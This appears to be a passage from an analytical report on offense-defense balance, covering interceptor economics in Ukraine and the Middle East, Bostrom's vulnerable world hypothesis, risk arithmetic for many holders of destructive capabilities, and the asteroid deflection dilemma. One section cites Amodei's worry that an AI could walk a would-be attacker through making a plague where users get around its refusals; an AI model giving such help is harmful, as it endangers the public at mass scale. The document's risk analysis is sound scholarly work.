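An attacker may give up rather than match a defender's investment. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker sees how well the defender is prepared and then chooses how hard to search. The attacker may at first search harder as the defender's searching improves, but it gives up once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold. That threshold is higher for valuable targets and lower when searching is expensive. Doubling both rates quadruples the product, so a defender who improves both can discourage an attacker even if the attacker's costs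 have halved.

### One interceptor for each attacker

A patch can protect every computer that installs it, but an interceptor missile can usually stop only one incoming missile and sometimes misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect missile defense to follow a different pattern. Let *A* be the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor hits, and *Q* the chance that an attacking missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the attacking missiles, the expected number of hits on targets is *QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

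Suppose *P* is 0.6 and *Q* is 1. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors produce 1.6 hits on average, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce 16. The defender stops the same share of missiles, but ten times as many get through. To keep hits at 1.6, the defender would need about 450 interceptors, so it must increase its forces more than twice as fast as the attacker.

In theory, an enormous number of interceptors could form a solid wall, and the defender would win. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted this because so many missiles would get in one another's way. They were more hopeful about drones, which can hover, coordinate and perhaps deal with several attackers in turn, but they considered an eventual advantage for defense plausible rather than likely. The interceptor drones that Ukraine was flying in early 2026 still worked mostly by ramming their targets or exploding close to them, so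 they were more like cheap missiles than a swarm that could form a solid wall.

### What the cost ratios leave out

Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have drawn wide attention to cost-exchange ratios. According to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million, while the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia launches cost as little as $35,000 each, a ratio of about 85 to 1 in the attacker's favor. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, about a tenth of the price of a Shahed, so a new defensive weapon seems to have made an offense-dominant contest defense-dominant.

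Destroying a drone can cost more than the price of one interceptor, however, because not every flight succeeds. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave the interceptors' success rate as more than 60 percent, but in February 2026 they made about 6,300 flights and destroyed just over 1,500 drones of various types, or about one for every four flights. Presumably many of the interceptors never reached a target. If every flight used up its interceptor, each kill cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000, which is about four times the advertised price but still less than the price of a Shahed. Russia also mixes in foam and plywood decoys, which Military Times puts at about a third of its mass attacks, and the defender may well lose money shooting those down.

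Defenders also pay for detection and crews. Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* ("A cheap drone does not mean a cheap kill") gives a hypothetical example with faster targets. A unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 drones and spends another $400,000 on finding targets, crews and maintenance, so each kill costs $24,000.

Ratios also go out of date. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that Russia turned to jet engines because Ukraine had become so good at stopping the slower models. The new drones evade most of the older defenses, but they cost several times as much to build and are also expensive to stop. Zoria's *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of them by late September 2026, while Russia planned to spend $12 billion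 on more. Both sides changed their weapons as well as buying more of them, so the exchange is not a clean test of how greater investment alone affects the balance between attack and defense.

Some cost ratios compare weapons that are rarely used against each other. ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math* compares a $4 million Patriot interceptor with a Shahed drone that costs $20,000 to $50,000, a ratio between 80:1 and 200:1. But CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and the Gulf states generally saved their Patriots for missiles. The Gulf states used helicopters, planes and short-range weapons against drones, and some of them reported stopping 80 to 90 percent of what Iran launched.

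Peter Mitchell, an American air defense officer, makes the more basic objection in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents. JINSA, an American think tank that favors close military ties with Israel, estimates in *Burn Rate* that Iran's missiles in the June 2025 war with Israel cost $1.1 to $6.6 billion and the interceptors about $1.5 billion, so it is unclear which side spent more. It also estimates that the interceptors prevented $15 billion in property damage. Firing them was therefore worthwhile by Mitchell's comparison, but a defender can run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of missiles even if every shot is worthwhile.

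A defender can run out of interceptors, because money can't always buy replacements in time. In those twelve days the United States used about 14 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles, and JINSA estimates that replacing them would take three to eight years at current production rates. A defender may therefore try to destroy missiles before they are launched. In the 2026 war, Iran's launches fell sharply after four days of American and Israeli bombing, and by the sixteenth day Israel reported that 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action.

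## How risk changes with the number of holders

Israel could bomb Iran's launchers because it faced one opponent with a limited number of them. If thousands of separate people hold a destructive capability, the defender has no similarly limited set of targets to strike, and the danger depends on how many holders there are and how likely each is to use it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

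Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have guessed at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people for hiding them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another.

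The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

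- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

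Bostrom's remedies for the first two features are far stronger policing and global governance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The number of holders matters most in cases like the easy bomb, though the hypothesis also covers technologies that tempt ordinary governments or consumers into doing harm. How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive. If the same team could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably be gone within a few years. A weapon that destroys only one city can also devastate civilization if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people use it, even without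 coordinating.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of *N* holders independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *Np* is well below 1, the risk is close to *Np*, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk.

| Holders | Yearly risk if each has a one-in-a-million chance | Risk over 50 years | Highest chance per holder that keeps yearly risk at 1% |
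|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1 in 100 million |

The average wait for the first catastrophe is about 1/(*Np*) years when the yearly risk is small. In the table, this is 100,000 years with ten holders and 100 years with 10,000 holders. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long technical civilizations survive, on Earth or elsewhere, once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end them.

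Risk grows with the number of holders even if none of them is malicious. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a world of ten billion people in which 500 each have a button that would destroy everything. If each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in a decade, the chance that somebody does is 99 percent. People who share a good goal can also judge a situation differently, so the more of them who can act alone, the more likely it is that one will act on a mistaken judgment. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If 100 scientists each have a 5 percent chance of deciding that publishing a dangerous design would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one publishes it is more than 99 percent.

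### What defense has to achieve

The formula so far leaves out defense. If defenders stop a fraction *s* of attempts, the expected number of disasters each year is *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*). Spreading a capability therefore lowers the risk only if the share of attempts that get through falls faster than the number of holders rises. Suppose there are ten holders and half of all attempts get through. Going to 10,000 holders multiplies the attempts by 1,000, so the risk falls only if less than 0.05 percent of attempts get through, which means defenders must stop more than 1,999 in every 2,000.

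Defense could improve that quickly if every holder also guarded everyone else. Suppose each holder independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping any given attempt, perhaps by noticing it or by repairing the weakness it relies on. The share of attempts that succeed is then 0.999^*N*. Expected disasters are 9.9*p* with ten holders, 368*p* with a thousand and 0.45*p* with 10,000. The risk rises and then falls, as it did when both sides invested more in searching software for flaws, and it is lower with 10,000 holders than with ten.

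This is the best case for distributed security, and it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Defenders who all use similar tools are likely to share some blind spots. If 1 percent of attempts use a method that nobody can stop, at least 100*p* disasters remain with 10,000 holders, ten times as many as with ten holders. Moving from few holders to many is also dangerous, because the risk peaks at around a thousand holders.

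### Where the simple formula misleads

The formula gives every holder the same *p*, but this assumption makes little difference to the result. If a million holders include ten who each have a one-in-ten chance of attacking and the rest are harmless, the yearly risk is 65 percent, almost the same as when everyone has a one-in-a-million chance. The risk depends mainly on the sum of the individual probabilities. Holders who would never attack or make a mistake add nothing to that sum, however many there are. Torres makes this point with two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everyone can get world-destroying weapons, but all the people are peaceful. In the other, a quarter of the people have access to a single weapon, and they are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer holders.

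Whether holders act independently matters more. Suppose a million holders are harmless in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year, perhaps during a wave of political violence, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking. Each holder's average risk is still one in a million per year, but the chance of any attack in a given year is about 1 percent, compared with 63 percent if holders acted independently. A year with attacks would typically have about a hundred of them. If a single attack would end civilization, this clustering makes people much safer. If each attack destroys one city, the expected losses are the same as before, but the survivors have to cope with them all at once. Imitation is worse than clustering alone because each attack causes others that would not otherwise have happened, which raises the average.

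A constant yearly *p* also obscures the difference between people who are always dangerous and people who might become so. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and everyone else is harmless for life. A random group of a million holders then has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such person. In the other 37 percent of cases, the group stays safe as long as its membership doesn't change. If instead each person has a one-in-a-million chance of turning violent in any given year, the group's chance of going ten years without anyone doing so is about 1 in 20,000. Screening holders once works well in the first case but does almost nothing in the second. Real populations presumably fall somewhere in between.

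Even counting the holders can be difficult. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but *N* may be larger than nine because several people within one state may be able to launch them. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for part of the Cold War the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command, and more officers had the physical ability to launch than had the authority. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

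Bostrom thinks it plausible, though he offers no measurement, that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also argues that halving the group would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, or how many attackers it would therefore take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number needed is anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the residual then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the group's new size and its old one. That gap spans about 0.3 of one tenfold range, and there are four such ranges, so halving the group matters in about 7.5 percent of cases.

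Halving *p* roughly halves the risk only when the risk is low. When the yearly risk is 1 percent, halving *p* cuts it to about half a percent. When *Np* is 10, halving *p* cuts the risk only from almost 100 percent to 99.3 percent. Reducing the number of would-be attackers is therefore valuable while dangerous capabilities are rare and much less so once they are common.

### Skill and the wish to kill

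The most important question about the formula is probably whether new holders will resemble old ones. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that they won't. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he suggests that the ability and the wish to cause mass death have been negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a plague. Amodei fears that AI could give the loner the specialist's skill by walking him through each step and helping when something goes wrong.

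Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 specialists are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-100-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is 0.01 percent. If ten million more people gain the ability, each with the same chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to about 10 percent. If each newcomer's chance is instead one in a million, a catastrophe within the year is almost certain.

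The evidence for the correlation consists mostly of a plausible profile and a few exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the American anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei stresses that such people are rare and that none of them used a contagious disease. Studies finding that many terrorists are fairly well educated seem to count against him. He answers that if an attack takes skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. This is logically sound, but it means that we can't tell from records of successful attacks whether he is right. Crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, are better evidence, and they suggest that some unskilled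 people want to kill.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument, which he has rarely heard from others, is that few of the people who could attack would do so. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of patient work, even with an AI's help. He adds that mass murder follows something like fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change.

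He replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for no apparent reason, ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers do prepare at length, and a rare motive has to appear only once. Still, he would bet against an attack coming as soon as one is widely possible, and expects the danger to build up over several years and millions of people. The point about fashions supports both sides, since it shows that people often leave an available method of killing unused, but also that *p* could rise suddenly if one attack made the method famous.

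Even if Amodei is right about motives, an AI that can explain how to make a weapon doesn't turn all its users into holders if it refuses to help. His argument applies fully only where people can get around the refusals or run a model that has none.

Amodei worries about small actors in this context because an attacker needs little power to destroy something that is hard to defend, which makes the most numerous actors the main concern. He worries about large actors when it comes to seizing power, because that requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous.

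### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

Torres (2016) asks in *Agential Risks* who would deliberately press a button that killed everyone. Such a person would have to want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival, which excludes most of the groups usually considered dangerous. States want to survive, and political terrorists want to change the world for people who will still be living in it. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have achieved its aims in Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Torres found no major religious group that combined mass suicide with the killing of everyone else. Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed only its own members, while Aum Shinrikyo expected its followers to survive the final war.

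The more likely candidates include lone attackers with a grudge, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a plague on other species, and people who conclude that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. A motive similar to the last has already led to an attack. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. The Justice Department attributes the attack to beliefs that included "pro-mortalism" and opposition to human birth. It also charged another man with shipping him large quantities of ingredients for explosives. We can't tell from this case whether he would have used something more destructive, but it does show that such people exist and that the means he had fell far short of what his ideology called for.

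Torres's test is stricter than Bostrom's definition, which requires only devastation. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* sorts dangerous actors by four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global or apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone with any of the first three aims could meet Bostrom's threshold while hoping to survive. Kaczynski, for example, wanted to bring down industrial society but did not want everyone dead. So even if almost nobody wants human extinction, that is weak evidence about how many people would accept a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.

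The size of the group can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance meant to catch attackers could produce more of them. A system that stops half of all attempts achieves nothing if it also doubles their number. Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how large the effect is, so his proposal is more a reason to study the question than to expect surveillance to fail.

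### Have small groups become more destructive?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving toward anything like easy nuclear weapons. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and other means, but says he has yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical killing power of weapons grew enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons had about the same killing power per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage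 done by small actors.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. Policymakers have to weigh the unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent against those it would cause, and he thinks people are bad at comparing the two.

His demand for data is reasonable, and it counts against anyone who says the trend is already visible. It counts less against the possibility of a black ball, which would break the trend. In Szilard's imaginary world, the figures would have looked reassuring until the week of the discovery. Sandberg's comparison also concerns weapons that somebody has to build, pay for and operate. The costs look very different for a capability that one group develops at great expense and everyone else can copy for almost nothing.

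## How a defensive tool becomes a means of attack

A million holders of smoke alarms would endanger nobody. Risk grows with the number of holders only if the thing they hold can do harm, and step 2 of the argument against distributed security claims that the means of protection often can. This happens in four ways:

- Defenders learn how an attack works, and attackers use the same knowledge.
- The equipment that stops an attack can also carry one out.
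- Protection makes it safer for its owner to strike first.
- The protector has powers that someone can capture, or that can misfire.

A defensive tool can become a means of attack in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Guarding a laboratory doesn't prevent the misuse of findings it has already published, and a shield that can't be used as a weapon may still make its owner more willing to start a war.

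### Knowledge that serves both sides

Defenders usually study how an attack would work and share their written findings with each other. An attacker who gets hold of the findings can skip the research. Copies cost almost nothing to make and nobody can recall them, so knowledge can spread faster than equipment. This risk is a central worry about research on software flaws and dangerous germs.

The same thing can happen where nobody has studied attacks. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro 1994) gives an example that involves only telescopes. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometer across whose orbits cross Earth's. Only about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to push it into Earth. But about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids of that size probably existed, and a proposed survey called Spaceguard would find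 nearly all of them. With 20 times as many to choose from, an attacker might expect a suitable one about every five years.

Sagan and Ostro still thought the survey was reasonable. It would cost about $300 million, it would show how serious the natural danger was, and its catalog would be useless to anyone without the rockets and bombs to move an asteroid. How much harm shared knowledge does depends on what else an attacker lacks. Someone with the asteroid catalog would still lack nearly everything needed for an attack, whereas someone who learns of a software flaw may need only a computer.

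### The same hardware: asteroid deflection

Sagan explained the larger problem to the public with a story about ancient Sicily, which Skeptic retells. The people of Camarina drained a marsh to improve their health, and their enemies crossed the drained land and wiped them out. Draining the marsh only removed a barrier, whereas a country that learned to steer asteroids would also have built a weapon.

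Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid would have to be at least about 1.5 kilometers wide to cause a global catastrophe. An asteroid that size would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They expected such an impact roughly once in 500,000 years, which is about a one-in-5,000 chance per century.

The most widely discussed defense was to explode nuclear weapons near the asteroid, preferably when it was closest to the Sun, where a push changes its orbit most. A single push that changed its speed by more than about a meter per second would break it apart, so the careful method was to "herd" it with several smaller explosions and measure its path after each one.

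Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also push a harmless one toward it. With Alan Harris and Greg Canavan, Sagan and Ostro calculated that about 60 megatons of explosions could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization. The problem is usually called the deflection dilemma, a name that appears in the title of the joint paper with Harris and Canavan. Sagan and Ostro also raised it in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, published in *Nature*.

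Suppose that a standing deflection system would stop every large natural impact, and that an impact caused by misuse would be as deadly as a natural one. The system would then do net harm if the yearly chance of misuse were above one in 500,000. If ten countries each had such a system, each would have to keep its yearly chance of misuse below one in five million.

Sagan and Ostro gave no figure for misuse but thought it was probably much more likely than a natural impact. They pointed out that near the end of the Second World War, Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves would need to survive. They also worried about religious fanatics, people bent on revenge and careless technicians. These examples don't measure the probability of misuse, but the threshold is so low that a skeptic would have to be extremely confident that misuse won't happen to put its probability below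 it.

The threshold is lower still if people can wait to build a system until they find a threat. Asteroid surveys would probably give decades of warning, which is enough time to build one. A system built in advance would then help only against impacts that would come before a new one could be finished.

| Share of natural impacts that only a system built in advance would stop | Yearly chance of misuse above which building it in advance does net harm |
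|---|---|
| All | 1 in 500,000 |
| A quarter | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 percent | 1 in 10 million |

Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets account for at most a quarter of the danger. Some comets would give only a few months' warning, and they doubted that anyone could afford a system able to stop those, so even the middle row is optimistic. The last row is about right if comets can't be stopped and the surveys miss one large asteroid in twenty. Sagan and Ostro therefore recommended looking for asteroids now and waiting to build anything that could move them until one was on its way.

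They also considered distributed security, in which many nations would hold deflection technology and each could undo another's misuse. They called this "wildly unrealistic" in the politics of the time, and said the same of giving the technology only to the United Nations. Aerospace Corporation (2021) still describes two American schools of thought, one wanting the United States to deflect an asteroid alone and the other preferring an international agency. It also describes the worry that foreign states could misuse any technology America shared.

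### How hard is it to aim an asteroid?

The best reply to Sagan and Ostro is that hitting Earth is much harder than missing it. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small planet, and perhaps one country on it.

A rough calculation that ignores the curve of the orbit and Earth's gravity shows the difference. A push of 2 centimeters per second moves an asteroid about 6,300 kilometers in ten years, which is roughly Earth's radius and so just about enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. An attacker who starts with an asteroid that would pass at the Moon's distance has to move it 60 times as far, which takes a push of 1.2 meters per second. Delivering that push in one blow would break the asteroid apart, and a 2 percent error in the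 push would make it miss. Asteroids that pass closer need a smaller push but are rarer, with only about a quarter as many passing within half the distance.

NASA's DART mission tested the defensive use of asteroid deflection in September 2022, when it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in Dimorphos's orbital period. The actual change was about 33 minutes. The recoil from rock thrown off by the crash contributed more momentum than the spacecraft itself.

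A defender benefits from a push many times stronger than the minimum, but an attacker who misjudged the push that badly would miss. DART is also far from a doomsday weapon. It changed the speed of Dimorphos by less than 3 millimeters per second, and an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe would have roughly 800 times the mass. The European Space Agency planned a follow-up mission, Hera, to survey the results in 2026, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*. Better knowledge of how asteroids respond to a push should help anyone who wants to move one, especially someone trying to hit a target, who needs the most precision.

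The reply that an attacker would lack control applies less to herding an asteroid with small pushes than to deflecting it with a single crash. A team that measures the asteroid's path after each push has the control an attacker needs. Sagan and Ostro recommended herding because it is safer for the defender, but that control also makes the most reliable defense the easiest to convert into a weapon.

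Founders Pledge adds that a defender with the same technology can push the asteroid away again. This works if the defender notices the threat in time. The change in speed needed to move an asteroid by one Earth radius rises from 2 centimeters per second with ten years' warning to 20 centimeters per second with one year's warning. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometers away, and suggested that an attacker might hide them behind the asteroid.

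Asteroids are also poor weapons for most purposes. RAND's *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* concluded that a country willing to wait a month or two could routinely find smaller asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons, but that the strike would come months after the decision, when the dispute might already be over. Nuclear powers already have faster weapons. People who want to kill everyone have little need for precision or speed, but Founders Pledge expects that contagious germs would be far cheaper for them.

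For these reasons, asteroid attacks are unlikely for now, though it remains unclear whether the chance is below one in ten million a year. The reasons would be weaker if people began to mine asteroids, because many companies might then move them routinely, and settlers on other worlds might not mind devastating Earth.

### When a shield makes it safer to strike first

A missile interceptor can worry a rival even if it can hit nothing except incoming missiles, because it can help its owner more in attack than in defense. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival attacks first, the shield hardly matters, since 900 warheads get through. But if the owner of the shield attacks first and destroys nine-tenths of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

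Even if neither country wants a war, the rival will probably decide it needs enough warheads to get past the shield after absorbing a first strike. It might double its arsenal to 2,000, so that 200 survive and 100 get through. It might hide more warheads in submarines, or plan to launch everything at the first sign of an attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

American officials put this reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, and he rejected it, arguing that defense is moral and attack is not. By 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty let each side defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two governments later cut the limit to one site per side. The treaty also banned space-based missile defenses.

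The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed some interceptors around missile silos. These help a country's missiles survive a first strike, which makes attacking it less tempting. But if a country had interceptors around all its cities, they would protect it from retaliation after it attacked first. The treaty in effect left both populations exposed so that neither government could expect to win. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because it wanted defenses against smaller powers such as North Korea.

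A missile shield can lead rivals to expand their arsenals even if it doesn't work well. A witness argued before Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that the American system did not work, but that prudent Russian and Chinese planners still had to allow for the possibility that it someday would. In Boston University's *Missile Defense Won't Save Us from Growing Nuclear Arsenals*, the security researcher Sanne Verschuren says she thinks nobody can build an impenetrable shield. If both are right, a country can pay for a shield that gives it little protection and still face a larger enemy arsenal.

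The dispute revived in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, since named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. These would hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before they can release warheads and decoys. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly called the plan deeply destabilizing. *St. Petersburg vs. the Golden Dome*, by the American campaign group Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, criticizes it as a shield that creates more swords. Supporters of the plan answer that other countries are enlarging their arsenals anyway, and that even a partial shield could stop an accidental launch or a small attack.

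Interceptors in orbit could also destroy satellites. A satellite is easier to hit than a missile because its path is predictable days ahead and the attacker chooses when to strike, whereas a missile gives only a few minutes' warning. In 2008 the US Navy destroyed a failed American satellite with a modified missile-defense interceptor, and in 2019 India destroyed one of its own with an interceptor from its missile-defense program. An orbital defense system that failed to stop missiles could therefore still destroy satellites. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most of them are far from an enemy launch site, but they regularly pass other countries' satellites.

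If several countries put such weapons in orbit, each would also have a reason to fire first. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) argues that armed forces mixed together in space are especially unstable. An aggressor can attack everywhere at once, while the victim's forces can respond only after a signal has reached them. The closer the weapons are to one another, the more this head start matters. Gubrud thought a global ban on weapons in orbit, and on aiming weapons from the ground at objects in space, was probably the most valuable new arms treaty possible.

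Gubrud's paper also shows that a purely passive defense can encourage a first strike. The paper concerns molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines assemble products molecule by molecule and build copies of themselves. A country that had it might dig deep shelters for its entire population within days. Combined with interceptors and with weapons that could destroy an opponent's missiles on the ground, the shelters might make a nuclear war look winnable. Gubrud expected that building them would alarm other nuclear powers.

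The effect depends on what weapons the other side has. A 1984 article in Physics Today recommends keeping space as disarmed as possible while countries have enormous nuclear arsenals. It also describes a possible "defense-dominated future" in which countries have banned nuclear weapons and use defenses to help enforce the ban. In the example above, a shield that stops 100 warheads is dangerous between rivals with 1,000 each. If both had agreed to disarm but one had secretly kept 20, the same shield would make those 20 useless.

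### Protectors that misfire or change hands

A defensive system that has to act faster than people can think needs permission to act without human approval. If it must also stop threats anywhere, it has to be deployed everywhere. The same speed and reach make its errors more harmful and make it more valuable to anyone who can take it over.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler feared that self-copying molecular machines might be released, by accident or on purpose, and would spread like germs and destroy living things. He proposed an "active shield", an automated defense made of similar machines that would find and destroy the dangerous ones, as white blood cells do with bacteria.

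Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, objected in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attacking the living world it was meant to protect. He did not think better engineering would solve this, and recommended giving up the most dangerous lines of research instead.

Joy's phrase "nothing could prevent" is stronger than the analogy supports. Nobody would choose to live without an immune system, even though some people develop autoimmune diseases. Joy's argument works better as a point about scale. When one person's immune system fails, everyone else's keeps working, but a single shield for the whole planet would have no backup. Separate local shields would be safer in this respect, although each could still damage its neighbors.

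Designers also can't easily make the shield more careful. Suppose it inspects a billion harmless objects a day and mistakes only one of them for a threat. If real attacks come once in ten years, it attacks something harmless about 3,650 times for every real threat. Having people check before it acts could reduce these mistakes, but would give a real attack time to grow. Gubrud suggests that self-copying machines might double in number every fifteen minutes or so. An hour's delay would then leave the shield with 16 times as many to destroy, and three hours' delay with about 4,000 times as many. John Robert Marlow, writing for Nanotechnology Now in 2004, saw no time for verification at all. He described active shields as weapons of mass destruction controlled by non-human intelligences and exposed to both computer error and malice.

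Rivals would have their own reasons to object to a worldwide active shield. Gubrud imagines insect-sized machines that slip into a country and disable its weapons at a set time. The shield would already be inside every country and able to take other machines apart, so only its list of targets would distinguish it from Gubrud's invasion force. An inspector could perhaps read the list, but the shield's controller could change it afterward.

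Molecular machines have not developed as Drexler expected, so this remains hypothetical. Existing defensive systems have failed in similar ways on a smaller scale. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American plane, killing three airmen. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update could crash them because the software had deep access to every machine it protected, which it needed to stop attackers who also had deep access.

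To capture a defensive tool, an enemy must be able to seize its controls. Founders Pledge considers whether terrorists who could never afford an asteroid deflection mission might hack into someone else's during a test or a real emergency. It thinks they would still struggle to hit Earth with a system designed only to push asteroids away. Designers of other defensive tools could copy this feature, since an attacker who seizes a tool can't make it do something it lacks the ability to do.

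### Tools that resist conversion

The four routes suggest testing any protective tool by whether it acts only on its owner's body, building or system, or gives the owner power over others. Jervis looked for defensive weapons among things that could not move. This test is based on what a tool can affect, so it also works for things that travel easily, such as masks and software.

A mask or an air filter cleans the air its owner breathes. It does not harm other people, and it may spare them an infection. Someone who steals one gains protection but no means of attack. If it breaks, the owner is no worse off than without it, unless a false sense of safety has made them careless.

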